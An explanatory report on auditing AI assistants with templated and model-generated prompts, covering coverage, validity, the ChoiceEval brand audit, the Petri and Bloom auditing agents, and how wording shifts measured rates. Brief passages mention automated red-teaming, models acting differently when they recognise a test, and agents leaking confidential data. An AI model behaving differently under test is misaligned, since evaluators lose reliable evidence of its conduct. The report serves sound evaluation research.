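# Auditing language models across many products with automatically generated prompts, and how far templated coverage can be trusted

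## What is an automated audit, and why are its prompts generated from templates?

An automated audit tests an AI assistant by sending it many prompts, recording the responses, scoring each one for some behaviour, and reporting how often the behaviour occurred. Scripts do most of this work. The auditor needs only a way to send prompts, not access to the model's internals, so someone outside the company behind the assistant can carry out the audit.

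Auditing in general is broader than automated auditing. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and communicating the results. The paper includes reviews of a developer's governance as well as tests of a model before release. Auditing a system from the outside comes from research on online platforms. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) quotes Metaxa and colleagues, who define it as "repeatedly and systematically querying an algorithm with inputs and observing the corresponding outputs". According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the vast majority of empirical platform audits work this way, which gives good evidence of effects but little understanding of the mechanism behind them.

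Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) followed this sequence in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, an audit of shopping advice. They submitted 117 product questions that real people had typed to chatbots, three times each, under five conditions: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the application programming interfaces (APIs) that give software developers access to the same companies' models, and the AI Overviews in Google Search. Of the 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. They scored the responses with an LLM judge, a language model that labels another system's output, after checking its labels against human ones. On the consumer-facing pages, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference ("my pick would be ...") in 79% of the responses that recommended something, Gemini in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. These figures are headline rates, the share of responses that show the audited behaviour.

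Regulators have reason to care about such figures. Product and service recommendations already made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations in a 2025 measurement that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to independent audits.

In this literature, "many products" can mean many AI systems or many things that prompts ask about. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses "products" for AI systems and tests seven. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) covers three AI systems, with questions about airlines, running shoes, hotel chains and other topics. In this report, a product is the good, service, brand or company that a prompt asks about, and an assistant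 is the AI system under test. Asking seven chatbots one question about headphones therefore audits seven assistants on one product.

### A running example

In an invented example, an auditor wants to know how often assistants recommend a product without mentioning its known drawbacks. The auditor has a list of 200 products and writes 12 templates. Each template is a fixed wording with a slot for the product's name, such as "Is {product} worth the money?", and a template with its slot filled is one item. This gives 200 × 12 = 2,400 items. The auditor sends each item to 4 assistants, 3 times each because answers vary between requests, and collects 2,400 × 4 × 3 = 28,800 responses. The pipeline is the whole process from the product list to the headline rate.

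Writing those 2,400 prompts by hand, at three minutes each, would take 120 hours, and part of the work would have to be repeated whenever the product list changed. The prompts might not be much more varied than templated ones, since a person writing a two-hundredth question about a household appliance tends to reuse earlier phrasing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that writing tests from scratch takes considerable creativity and effort, and often produces tests that are expensive or low in coverage. Templates also allow a fairer comparison than free composition, because if every product goes into the same 12 wordings, a difference between two products cannot come from one having had easier questions.

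The central worry about templated audits is that adding products adds items but no new wordings. All 28,800 responses come from 12 wordings, and extending the list to 2,000 products would produce 24,000 items and 288,000 responses from the same 12.

The large number of responses can make the headline rate look more precise than it is. Suppose the rate is 30%. If the auditor treats the 28,800 responses as independent, the 95% margin of error is about half a percentage point either way. But if the rate varies between template wordings with a standard deviation of σ points, the average over *W* wordings has an error of about σ/√*W*, however many products the auditor adds. With σ = 10 and *W* = 12, that error is 2.9 points, which makes the margin about 6 points, more than ten times the first figure. Even this margin is optimistic, because it treats the 12 wordings as a random draw from all the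 ways people ask, when one or two people probably wrote them quickly. The auditor would have to measure σ, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites accuracy swings of up to 76 points from trivial changes of format.

### Where templated tests came from

The method is older than language models. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how American civic organisations and researchers surveyed discrimination in their own communities in the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1970s, the US housing department sponsored large in-person audits that documented discrimination against Black tenants and homebuyers. Such audits compare testers who are similar except in the trait under study.

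Live testers are expensive, and no two people match exactly. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used fictitious résumés instead. They sent nearly 5,000 in response to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly gave each one a distinctively White or African American name. Applicants with White names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African American names needed about 15. The researchers first built templates by altering the résumés of real job seekers, so that the fictitious ones would stay realistic.

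They complained that budgets for the older method allowed only a few pairs of testers, so any one mismatched pair could easily drive the results. The running example has almost the same problem with its twelve templates, because one odd wording, repeated across 200 products, supplies a twelfth of the data. Replacing testers with paper résumés did not remove the problem. Lahey and Beasley (2009), in *Computerizing audit studies*, listed "template bias" among the major concerns with the traditional method and argued that having a computer create the résumés could greatly reduce it.

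Researchers applied this idea to software. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes Sandvig and colleagues' taxonomy of algorithm audits, which was inspired by the social-science audit study. One of the taxonomy's five designs is the "sock puppet" audit, in which researchers create fake user accounts and watch how the system treats them. A templated audit of an assistant is similar, with a script sending the messages a customer would send.

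Templates proper were first used in language technology to test classifiers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, generated 8,640 sentences from eleven templates and ran them through 219 systems that rate the emotion in a text. Seven templates had slots for a person and an emotion word, and each produced 1,200 sentences from 60 ways of naming a person and 20 emotion words. The other four had only the person slot and produced 60 sentences each, less than 3% of the collection in total. A plain average over such a set gives the most weight to the templates with the most slot values, which has nothing to do with how people write. This was less of a problem for Kiritchenko and Mohammad because they compared sentences that differed only in the person named.

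Two years later Ribeiro and colleagues turned the practice into a general method called CheckList. A user writes a template with slots for words such as a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and the software fills in every combination, producing sentences such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". Google's commercial sentiment system failed 76.4% of the negation tests in the paper's opening illustration. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

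Much of the trouble with templated audits comes from the difference between finding bugs and estimating how often they occur. One failing sentence proves that a fault exists, even if customers never write sentences like it. The 76.4% is a failure rate on template sentences about negation and shouldn't be used as the failure rate on real customer reviews. An auditor who uses the method to estimate how often an assistant misleads shoppers also needs a reason to think that the test items resemble what shoppers ask.

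Language models began to write the tests themselves in 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues published separate work on automated red-teaming and model-written evaluations. In automated red-teaming, one model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful output from another. In model-written evaluations, a model drafts the questions that measure another model's behaviour. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) organised red-teaming into stages. Developers first have a model list harmful topics, text formats and world regions. They then prune the lists, decide how many samples to take from each, and have the model write a prompt for each combination.

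Radharapu and colleagues' demonstration produced 3,269 prompts in far more varied language than a dozen templates could give, but the coverage was uneven. Five place names accounted for 53.4% of all the regions mentioned, and 13 text formats appeared in only one prompt each. They present the set as a first pass that developers can rebalance, which is reasonable for red-teaming, but in an audit that reports a rate, the imbalance would directly affect that rate.

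Model-written test items are now common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 31.2% included model-generated items, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In shopping audits, Rienecker and colleagues had a model write more than 2,000 questions from descriptions of customer types, such as budget-conscious shoppers. This method supplies more wordings, but a short set of instructions still governs all of them.

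### Validity and coverage

A headline rate can go wrong in several ways, and psychologists and software engineers had names for most of them before assistants existed.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. A construct is a quantity that cannot be measured directly, such as favouritism towards a brand. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. Suppose an auditor uses the template "Why do people like {product}?" and counts favourable answers. The rate will be high for nearly every product because the question is worded to elicit praise, so it measures the model's willingness to follow that wording more than its favouritism.

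Sometimes it is unclear what a test is meant to measure. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 prompt- and template-based tests of social bias and found that 22% left it unclear how a good model would behave. In one template they cite, the model completes a sentence saying that people from some country are pirates, and it is unclear whether an unbiased model should rate Somalia and landlocked Austria as equally likely. The same problem arises when a shopping audit finds that an assistant favours large brands, because somebody has to decide what share of recommendations a brand with a fifth of the market should get.

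Ecological validity is whether a test's conditions resemble those of real use. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) define it as the degree to which findings generalise to naturally occurring scenarios. The first departure from it they list is synthetic language, which includes templated language. Wang and colleagues divide ecological validity into the content of the prompt, the task, and the context of the exchange. An auditor might send "Which noise-cancelling headphones offer the best value?" through an API, while a shopper types "good headphones for plane under 100" into the free website, so both content and context differ. Context matters even when the words are identical. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, and on average the two had only 12.0%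 of their displayed source domains in common.

Coverage is the share of real requests, weighted by how often they occur, that the audit's items represent. The weighting has a precedent in software testing, the operational profile, which Musa (1993) defines in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In a telephone example, Musa (1999) gives fax calls 15% of the test cases because they make up 15% of the traffic. If *p*ₖ is the share of real requests of kind *k*, coverage is the sum of *p*ₖ over the kinds that at least one item represents.

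Suppose, in the same invented example, that 40% of real requests about the 200 products ask for a recommendation, 25% compare two products, 20% seek reassurance about a product the shopper has already chosen, and 15% concern problems after buying. Six of the templates ask for recommendations and six for comparisons. Coverage is then 65% of real requests, and the other 35% is uncovered use.

Even if the templates covered every kind of request, the overall rate could still be wrong, because it also depends on how common each kind is. If the assistants omit drawbacks in 30% of recommendations and 10% of comparisons, using six templates for each gives a rate of 20%, while weighting the two kinds by their real frequency gives 22.3%. *Trace2Eval* (2026) checks both coverage and proportions for coding assistants by comparing the kinds of activity in test sets, and how common each kind is, with those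 in logged requests. A shopping auditor without such logs has to guess the weights. Adding products would extend the audit to goods missing from the original list, but it would add no data on reassurance or problems after purchase, because none of the 12 templates covers either.

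## How does a pipeline turn a list of products into test prompts?

In the running example, 35% of real requests went untested because the auditor wrote templates for only two kinds of request. The auditor made that choice before any assistant had answered a question, and no later step could make up for it. Several other choices limit coverage just as firmly, though they look like routine programming. In pseudocode, the whole pipeline is short:

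```
products  = load_product_list()                # 200 names
kinds     = ["recommendation", "comparison"]
templates = write_wordings(kinds, per_kind=6)  # 12 templates

items = []
for t in templates:
    for p in products:
        items.append(fill(t, p))               # 2,400 items
items = remove_duplicates(drop_malformed(items))

for a in assistants:                           # 4 assistants
    for item in items:
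        for run in 1..3:
            response = ask(a, item)            # new conversation
            answer   = extract(response)
            save(a, item, run, score(answer))

headline_rate = mean(saved scores)
```

### What each step fixes

The pipeline first draws product names from a source, such as a retailer's catalogue, to make the list of 200. A bestseller list leaves out old and obscure products that people still own and ask about. The form of the names matters too, since shoppers may write "the new Sonys" where the list has a full model number. Some audits have no product list. Rienecker and colleagues start from topics such as laptops, ask assistants for recommendations, and collect the brands they name. This shows which brands dominate the recommendations, but not how an assistant describes a brand it never recommends.

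Next, the auditor decides which kinds of request to include and how many templates each one gets. These choices determine what the audit covers and how much each kind of request counts toward the headline rate. For templates with two slots, such as "{product A} or {product B}?", the auditor must also choose which products to pair, because 200 products form 19,900 pairs. An audit that pairs only products of similar price won't test how the model answers shoppers who are deciding whether to pay more.

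The auditor writes templates for each kind of request, then fills in their slots to produce the test prompts. Each template has to suit all 200 products, so the auditor tends to write general questions such as "Is {product} worth the money?". Questions about particular features are left out at this stage, because a question like "Will {product} stay in my ears when I run?" makes no sense for the kettles on the list.

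A filtering script may drop generated prompts that are vague, ungrammatical or nearly identical to others. But real shoppers type vague and ungrammatical requests, and thousands of them may type nearly the same one. Once the script removes near-duplicates, a very common question counts no more than a rare one.

When submitting the prompts, the auditor chooses the language, the country the requests come from, the account settings, and whether each prompt starts a new conversation. Starting a new conversation each time keeps one answer from influencing the next, but it also rules out follow-up questions.

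Extraction then converts each response into data a script can count. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) searched each response for text resembling one of the permitted answers, then used the positive or negative words around each match to decide which answer the model had endorsed. Shopping advice is often conditional ("this one for travel, that one for the office"), and a method that records a single choice loses the conditions.

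Scoring turns the extracted answers into the headline rate, and the auditor has to choose the denominator. Suppose the assistants recommend something in 80 of every 100 responses, and 24 of those recommendations leave out the drawbacks. The rate is 24% of all responses or 30% of recommendations. Both are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't work out the other.

### Four ways to generate the wordings

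Pipelines differ most in how they produce the wordings. Four kinds of generator are in use, and some audits combine them.

| Generator | What a person supplies | Where the variety comes from | Same prompts for every assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-filling | Templates and word lists | The number of templates | Yes |
| Two-stage | A subject area | A model's list of topics, then its questions on each | Yes |
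| Persona-based | Descriptions of customer types | The types, and the model that writes their questions | Yes |
| Adaptive agent | A paragraph of instructions | The agent's reactions to each response | Usually not |

Slot-filling can turn a few hundred templates into tens of thousands of prompts. Knipper and colleagues tested language models for eight cognitive biases, which are systematic distortions of judgement such as leaning too heavily on the first number mentioned. They wrote 220 template scenarios, such as one about a craftsman trying to work out the average weight of a tool. A script filled each template 25 times, drawing phrases from lists and computing numbers from formulas, which gave 5,500 scenarios. Writing each scenario at five levels of detail made 27,500 prompts. The team sent these to 45 models, some of them at several settings of randomness, and collected 2,887,500 responses.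 The great advantage of this method is that the auditor knows where every word came from and can easily find why two versions get different answers, but all the responses still concern only 220 situations.

In two-stage generation, a language model first lists topics and then writes questions on each. The red-teaming pipeline of Radharapu and colleagues worked roughly this way. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) used a simpler form to test whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answers politically sensitive questions differently from its competitors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 100 questions in ten categories on subjects sensitive in China, and eight systems answered them all. The researchers converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each system's vectors were from the others'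 for the same question. An LLM judge also rated features of the responses, such as evasiveness.

Comparing systems on identical questions is a good way to audit them when there is no correct answer, and a shopping auditor could do the same. The statistics are more doubtful, because Arbabi and Kerschbaum assume that the questions are independent, but questions in the same category share a subject, and one model wrote them all. If there are ten questions per category and the scores of any two in the same category have a correlation of 0.2, then 100 questions give about as much information as 36 independent ones, because the effective number is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2).

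The list of topics also limits everything that follows. If the model omits warranty claims in the first stage, no warranty question can appear in the second. An auditor can read and correct a list of ten topics in minutes, so this is the easiest stage for a person to step in. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea by extending AdaTest, an earlier tool in which a language model proposes topics and tests while a person discards the bad ones and organises the rest. The researchers expected AdaTest's suggestions to lack diversity, because generated text doesn't adequately represent the diversity of the real world. Their version adds a box where the auditor can request particular tests, and a tree that shows the topics covered so far, with passes and failures. Practitioners who used it on two commercial systems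 found failures on 26 topics.

### ChoiceEval, a persona-based audit

ChoiceEval, a brand audit by Rienecker and colleagues, builds its prompts from personas. The researchers defined nine consumer types, including budget-conscious, health-conscious and convenience-seeking buyers. They drew these from marketing research, mainly VALS (Values and Lifestyles), a scheme that groups customers by their values instead of their age or income. GPT-4o adapted each type to each topic, so that for airlines the "Performance and Quality" type became frequent flyers and people seeking premium service. For each type, it then wrote 23 questions that such people might ask while weighing their options. This gives 207 questions per topic, or 2,070 across the ten topics reported. The researchers checked the questions by hand. They ran the audit on 20 topics in total.

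Each buyer type supplies exactly a ninth of the questions, so buyers who care about health and wellness count as much as budget-conscious buyers even when the topic is laptops or phone contracts. That probably doesn't match real demand. The script also sent each question in a new chat with no description of the persona, so a persona could affect the answer only through the question's wording. One question in the airline set was "which airlines have the best reputation for on-time flights", which almost any traveller could have asked. The paper found that preferences persist across personas, but this may be partly because such questions reveal little about the person asking.

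GPT-4o extracted the top five recommendations from each response five times. The five entities with the most votes became the final list, and a person merged variants such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". Voting removes most random mistakes. If each run has an independent one in ten chance of making a given mistake, a majority of five runs will make it less than 1% of the time. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, because all five runs use the same model and instructions.

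The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For each assistant and topic, they identified the favourite (the entity in the most top-five lists) and calculated the share of the 207 responses that included it.

| Topic | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 91.0% | Samsung, 100.0% |
| Telecoms | T-Mobile, 93.2% | Verizon, 88.0% | Verizon, 85.5% |
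| Electric cars | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 90.7% | Tesla, 88.9% |
| Wine countries | US, 86.1% | France, 90.4% | France, 100.0% |
| Running shoes | Nike, 85.9% | Brooks, 69.8% | Nike, 72.5% |
| Laptops | Dell, 85.3% | Lenovo, 69.9% | Dell, 82.1% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 64.4% | Marriott, 42.5% |
| Universities | Stanford, 64.4% | Stanford, 84.6% | Stanford, 48.3% |
| Travel destinations | US, 49.2% | US, 32.6% | US, 32.3% |
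| Weekend getaways | Portland, 28.0% | Asheville, 30.6% | Paris, 51.2% |

The averages are 71.2% for Gemini, 75.9% for GPT and 70.3% for DeepSeek. Rienecker and colleagues read them as evidence of stable preferences, but the percentages mean different things in different topics. In a market with only eight plausible brands, an assistant that picked five at random would name any given brand 62.5% of the time. Samsung's 91% to 100% is therefore less striking than Paris's 51.2%, since there are hundreds of cities to choose from. The differences between assistants are also hard to interpret, because GPT gave direct recommendations 97.5% of the time and Gemini only 73%, and a response without a recommendation can't include the favourite.

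The paper's evidence of stability comes from running the same 207 laptop questions five times. The brand rankings correlated across runs at 0.95 or higher for every assistant, so chance variation between runs hardly affects them. These correlations don't measure how much the rankings would change with different questions.

### The American tilt

For eight topics, the researchers also compared how often the assistants recommended entities from the United States, Europe and Asia. For each consumer type they counted the recommendations *n* from each region and calculated

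log((*n*_US + 0.5) / (*n*_Europe + 0.5)),

then averaged the nine results. Zero means equal numbers, and a score of 1.95 means seven American recommendations for each European one. GPT named American entities significantly more often than European ones in all eight topics, and more often than Asian ones in seven. Smartphones were the exception, with a slight lead for Asian brands. Gemini's lead was significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. In the discussion, Rienecker and colleagues write that the ratios for these two assistants approached or exceeded 7 to 1 in all comparisons. Their own tables show that level in 17 of 32. For electric cars, for instance, GPT named about three American brands for every European one.

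Some of the largest ratios depend on the method. The researchers dropped entities that appeared in fewer than 5% of a topic's responses, which can reduce a region's count to zero. The added 0.5 then determines the result. Gemini's score for weekend getaways is 3.86 against both Europe and Asia, which suggests that no city from either region met the 5% threshold. A score of 3.86 corresponds to 47 to 1, or about 23 American recommendations against none. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 would give 24 to 1. The American lead would be just as real, but "47 times as often" isn't a meaningful description of it because the ratio depends so heavily on the number added.

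Equal numbers are also a strange standard for some topics, since Europe has few large laptop makers, so the researchers checked several topics against outside figures. In running shoes, four of the ten largest companies are American, three European and three Asian, yet the assistants mostly recommended American brands. The 2025 QS university ranking has five European universities and four American ones in its top ten, while the assistants' top tens were mostly American. The case for a real tilt is much stronger with these comparisons than with the ratios alone.

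The check on weekend getaways is less convincing. Nine of GPT's ten most recommended cities and all ten of Gemini's were American, while the ten cities that international travellers visit most are all in Asia or Europe. But a weekend getaway is usually a short trip from home, so international visitor numbers are the wrong comparison. The researchers asked every question in English, from Sweden. "Weekend getaway" is a mostly American phrase, and a British traveller might say "city break" instead. With no other information about where the user lives, an assistant may infer from the phrase that they are American, which would make Asheville a sensible suggestion. Telecoms have a similar problem, because someone in Sweden can't sign up with Verizon for a home mobile contract.

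Wording can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek received the same questions and favoured Paris. To test whether the American cities come from assumptions about users or a general preference for American places, an auditor could state a home city in each question, replace "weekend getaway" with "city break", and ask again in Swedish. If the American cities disappeared once the question mentioned Stockholm, assumptions about users would be the cause. Rienecker and colleagues leave language and location to future work.

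The weekend getaways topic strongly affects the paper's contrast between American and Chinese assistants. The abstract describes DeepSeek as more balanced, and its average scores are lower. But without weekend getaways, DeepSeek and Gemini both average 1.9 over the other seven topics in the comparison with Asia. In the comparison with Europe, DeepSeek is still lower, at 1.8 against Gemini's 2.3.

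The researchers collected the data in March 2025, and the companies have since replaced all three models. The percentages describe those versions, so a regulator would have to run the questions again to assess current assistants.

### Adaptive agents: Petri and Bloom

Slot-filling, two-stage and persona-based pipelines write all their prompts before the tested model responds. An auditing agent is instead a language model that converses with the tested model, writing each new message after reading the previous answer. Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025, arguing that there were now too many behaviours for researchers to test by hand.

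A Petri audit begins with a seed, typically a paragraph describing a situation to explore. An auditor model invents a user, writes background instructions for the assistant under test, and starts talking to it. The auditor can also simulate the results of tools, such as a web search. If the assistant resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. An LLM judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each dimension. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists over 170 built-in seeds, 38 scoring dimensions, and a default limit of 30 turns per conversation.

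Petri is now in its third version, which had reached release 3.0.9 by May 2026. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version, which added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests look more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic then handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI evaluations, so that the tool would be independent of any AI developer. Version 3 lets users change the auditor model and the system under test separately. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software of a real deployment.

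Petri is better for finding bad behavior than for measuring how often it happens, mainly because the auditor model can roll back a conversation and try again. Suppose an assistant leaves out a product's drawbacks in 10% of conversations, and the auditor model gets five independent attempts at each scenario. It will find the omission at least once in 41% of scenarios (1 − 0.9⁵). Shoppers can't rewind a conversation until the assistant gives bad advice, so 41% would be a poor estimate of how often they encounter the omission. The auditor model also responds to what each assistant writes, so different assistants receive different prompts.

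*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that Anthropic's researchers built for measurement, which works in four stages. A model studies a description of the behaviour, a model invents scenarios meant to bring it out, another plays the user in each scenario, and a judge scores the transcripts. The result is an elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more out of 10. Bloom doesn't use rollbacks, and it has an option to send every assistant identical single prompts. However, the scenarios are designed to produce the behaviour, and a conversation can end as soon as the behaviour appears. The elicitation rate may therefore be far higher than the rate in ordinary use.

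As with slot-filling, a Bloom test can have more conversations than distinct ideas. With the diversity setting at 0.2, a test of 50 conversations contains ten scenarios in five versions each. In the current implementation, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, users set the number of scenarios and the number of variations on each, so five scenarios with two variations each produce 15 evaluations, counting the originals. One built-in variation, "noise", changes a detail such as the user's name.

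The choice of model to write the scenarios matters too. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions from the same instructions, GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while xAI's Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The choice of model to play the user can matter just as much. In a test comparing an ordinary assistant with one instructed to grow steadily more peppy, the gap between them was about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six when other models did. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full configuration with every Bloom result, which is sensible because the result means little without it.

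Neither Petri nor Bloom naturally starts from a product list, and running long conversations about each of 200 products would be expensive. An auditor could instead use Petri on a few products to find kinds of request the model handles badly, then write templates for those requests and run them across the whole list. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend using Petri to find behaviours and then Bloom to measure how common they are.

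### Enumeration and the meaning of "complete"

Another approach tries to list the possibilities systematically and measure what existing tests miss. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that use tools to take actions such as sending emails or transferring money. Its system, SafeAudit, has a language model list 25 patterns in which a sequence of actions could go wrong. In one, an agent searches the contacts for the "billing head", finds two people, and sends confidential accounts to an outside contractor. The model then turns each pattern into 20 concrete cases with different users and circumstances, for a total of 500 per environment.

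To find out whether an existing test set already covers the new cases, the researchers turn that test set into safety rules. For each old test, a model writes a rule, starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would have prevented the failure. An algorithm picks a small set of rules that together handle all the old tests, and a person removes the redundant ones. The researchers then add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and run the new cases. Any case that still ends in unsafe behaviour counts as uncovered. This is a good test of novelty because it checks whether rules drawn from the old tests prevent the new failure, rather than whether the prompts look alike.

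Chen and colleagues applied the method to three test sets in 12 environments and report that the existing tests miss more than 20% of unsafe behaviours. This uncovered rate varies greatly with the model inside the agent. In one email environment, it was 56.4% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for Qwen3-32B and 9.8% for GPT-5. Across five environments, GPT-5's rates ran from 6.6% to 13.4%, well below 20%. A stronger model can apply a rule to situations the rule doesn't mention, so the uncovered rate depends on the model as much as on the test set.

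The percentage is also a share of the cases that SafeAudit generated. SafeAudit instructed the generating model to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, which raises the uncovered rate by design. That is reasonable for finding gaps, but an uncovered rate of 20% doesn't mean that 20% of real use is uncovered, because listing cases doesn't measure how often each kind of request occurs.

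Because the possible failures have no limit, Chen and colleagues don't claim absolute completeness and propose a curve instead. As they drew more cases from a generated pool, the rate of failures uncovered rose and then levelled off. The plateau may only mean that the generating model had stopped producing new kinds of cases, not that the search was nearly finished. The researchers' separate check for new patterns has a related weakness. GPT-5-mini, which had also written cases for the study, sorted the existing tests into a scheme with five ways a fault can arise and four points at which it can occur. A kind of failure that the model doesn't recognise would be missing from both the cases and the scheme.

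A second model may miss many of the same request types as the first, because language models learn from much the same text. An auditor could estimate how many types are missing the way ecologists estimate the size of an animal population, by sampling twice and counting the overlap, but shared gaps would make the estimate too low. Suppose one model lists 40 kinds of question about headphones, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two lists contain 46 different kinds, so only about four seem to be missing. If shoppers ask another 30 kinds of question that neither model would produce, the calculation still gives 50, because it assumes that the lists are independent. To find those 30, the auditor needs requests that no model wrote, such as logged conversations or messages to a shop's customer service.

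## How much do the results depend on the wording of the templates?

Even after finding every kind of request, an auditor still has to choose how to word each one. A shopper asking about the price of a kettle might say "Is it worth the money?", "Is it good value?" or "Would I be overpaying?" The template effect is how much a result changes when the wording changes but the product and the request stay the same. Twelve templates are plenty if this effect is small, but if it is large, a different set of twelve would have produced a different headline rate.

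### Early studies of reworded templates

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took templates that other researchers had used to measure social bias and reworded them by hand. They changed a tense, swapped active for passive, used a synonym or added a harmless phrase, and a small group of experts voted on which rewordings to keep. Then they measured the bias again on four tasks, using the language model RoBERTa.

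One task, rating the emotion in a sentence, used seven of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates. In one rewording, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". For each wording, the researchers tested whether the model scored sentences about men and women differently. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the result. In nine of those a significant difference disappeared, in three a new one appeared, and in one the direction reversed. The count of 13 probably overstates the problem, because a tiny change can make a barely significant result insignificant.

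The effect sizes on other tasks are more convincing. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The original bias test used a single template with about two million fillings, such as "An accountant bought a car" followed by "A man bought a car". The right answer is always "neither". With the original wording, the model gave that answer 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. With the template in the passive voice, the model gave that answer 17.5 points more often for female words. The original two million items could not reveal this dependence on wording because they all had the same sentence structure.

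In a third task, the model filled gaps in sentences, and the researchers measured the share of positive traits it associated more with men than with women. That share was 21.7% for "[person] is [trait]", 66.5% for "[person] was [trait]" and 6.1% for "[person] can be described as [trait]". In the fourth task, detecting abusive language, one of the five templates produced about 95% of the sentences, so the overall bias score was nearly the same as that template's score.

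Some of what a test measures may come from the template alone. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, openings such as "The metalsmith said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In the large version of GPT-2, the gap averaged 17.5 points with templates and 3.8 points with sentences adapted from Wikipedia. When they replaced the profession in the templates with the word "person", the gap was still 13.1 points, about three quarters of its original size.

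An auditor of shopping assistants could use this control by filling each template with an invented brand. If an assistant praises the invented brand almost as warmly as the real ones, most of the praise for the real brands comes from the template.

The gap also varied widely among the 17 templates, from 0.6 points for "The {profession} wanted that" to 26.6 for "The {profession} drove because". Templates ending in "because" averaged 16.7 points and those ending in "that" averaged 6.4. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because both pronouns are less likely after a phrase like "wanted that", which shrinks any gap between them. If the bias is instead measured as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", the two groups' averages are close, at 2.5 and 2.3. An auditor should check whether an effect also appears under a different measure before attributing it to a template.

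### Rewording tests on newer models

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are far weaker than current assistants, and neither was built to answer shoppers' questions. Studies of newer models have found more mixed results.

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, chose five types of rewording meant to resemble differences between real users: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the rewordings, and automatic filters removed bad ones. Nine open models with one to twelve billion parameters then answered multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes and general knowledge.

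Rewording the questions changed average accuracy only slightly, by at most 1.8% on the stereotype questions and 3.8% on the knowledge questions. The researchers found larger changes when they separated the results by type of rewording and by subject. For Gemma 3 12B, the strongest model, switching the voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. The results for voice are the least trustworthy, though, because people who checked the rewordings that had passed the filter accepted only 43% of the voice changes, compared with 93% of the formal ones. Some of the 7.3% drop may therefore come from rewordings that changed the meaning.

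Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger numbers in *The Wording Effect*. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge, and had a language model reword each problem about 20 times without changing the answer. They then tested eight open models on every version. On average, the share of problems a model solved in at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every wording.

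The best and worst cases can be far apart even when a model's average score is the same for every template. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering any wording of a problem correctly, independently of the other wordings. It would get all 21 versions right on only 34% of problems and at least one right on practically all of them, a gap of 66 points. The 75-point gap therefore doesn't mean that a change of template moves a score by 75 points, and the best and worst cases are of little use to an auditor who reports an average.

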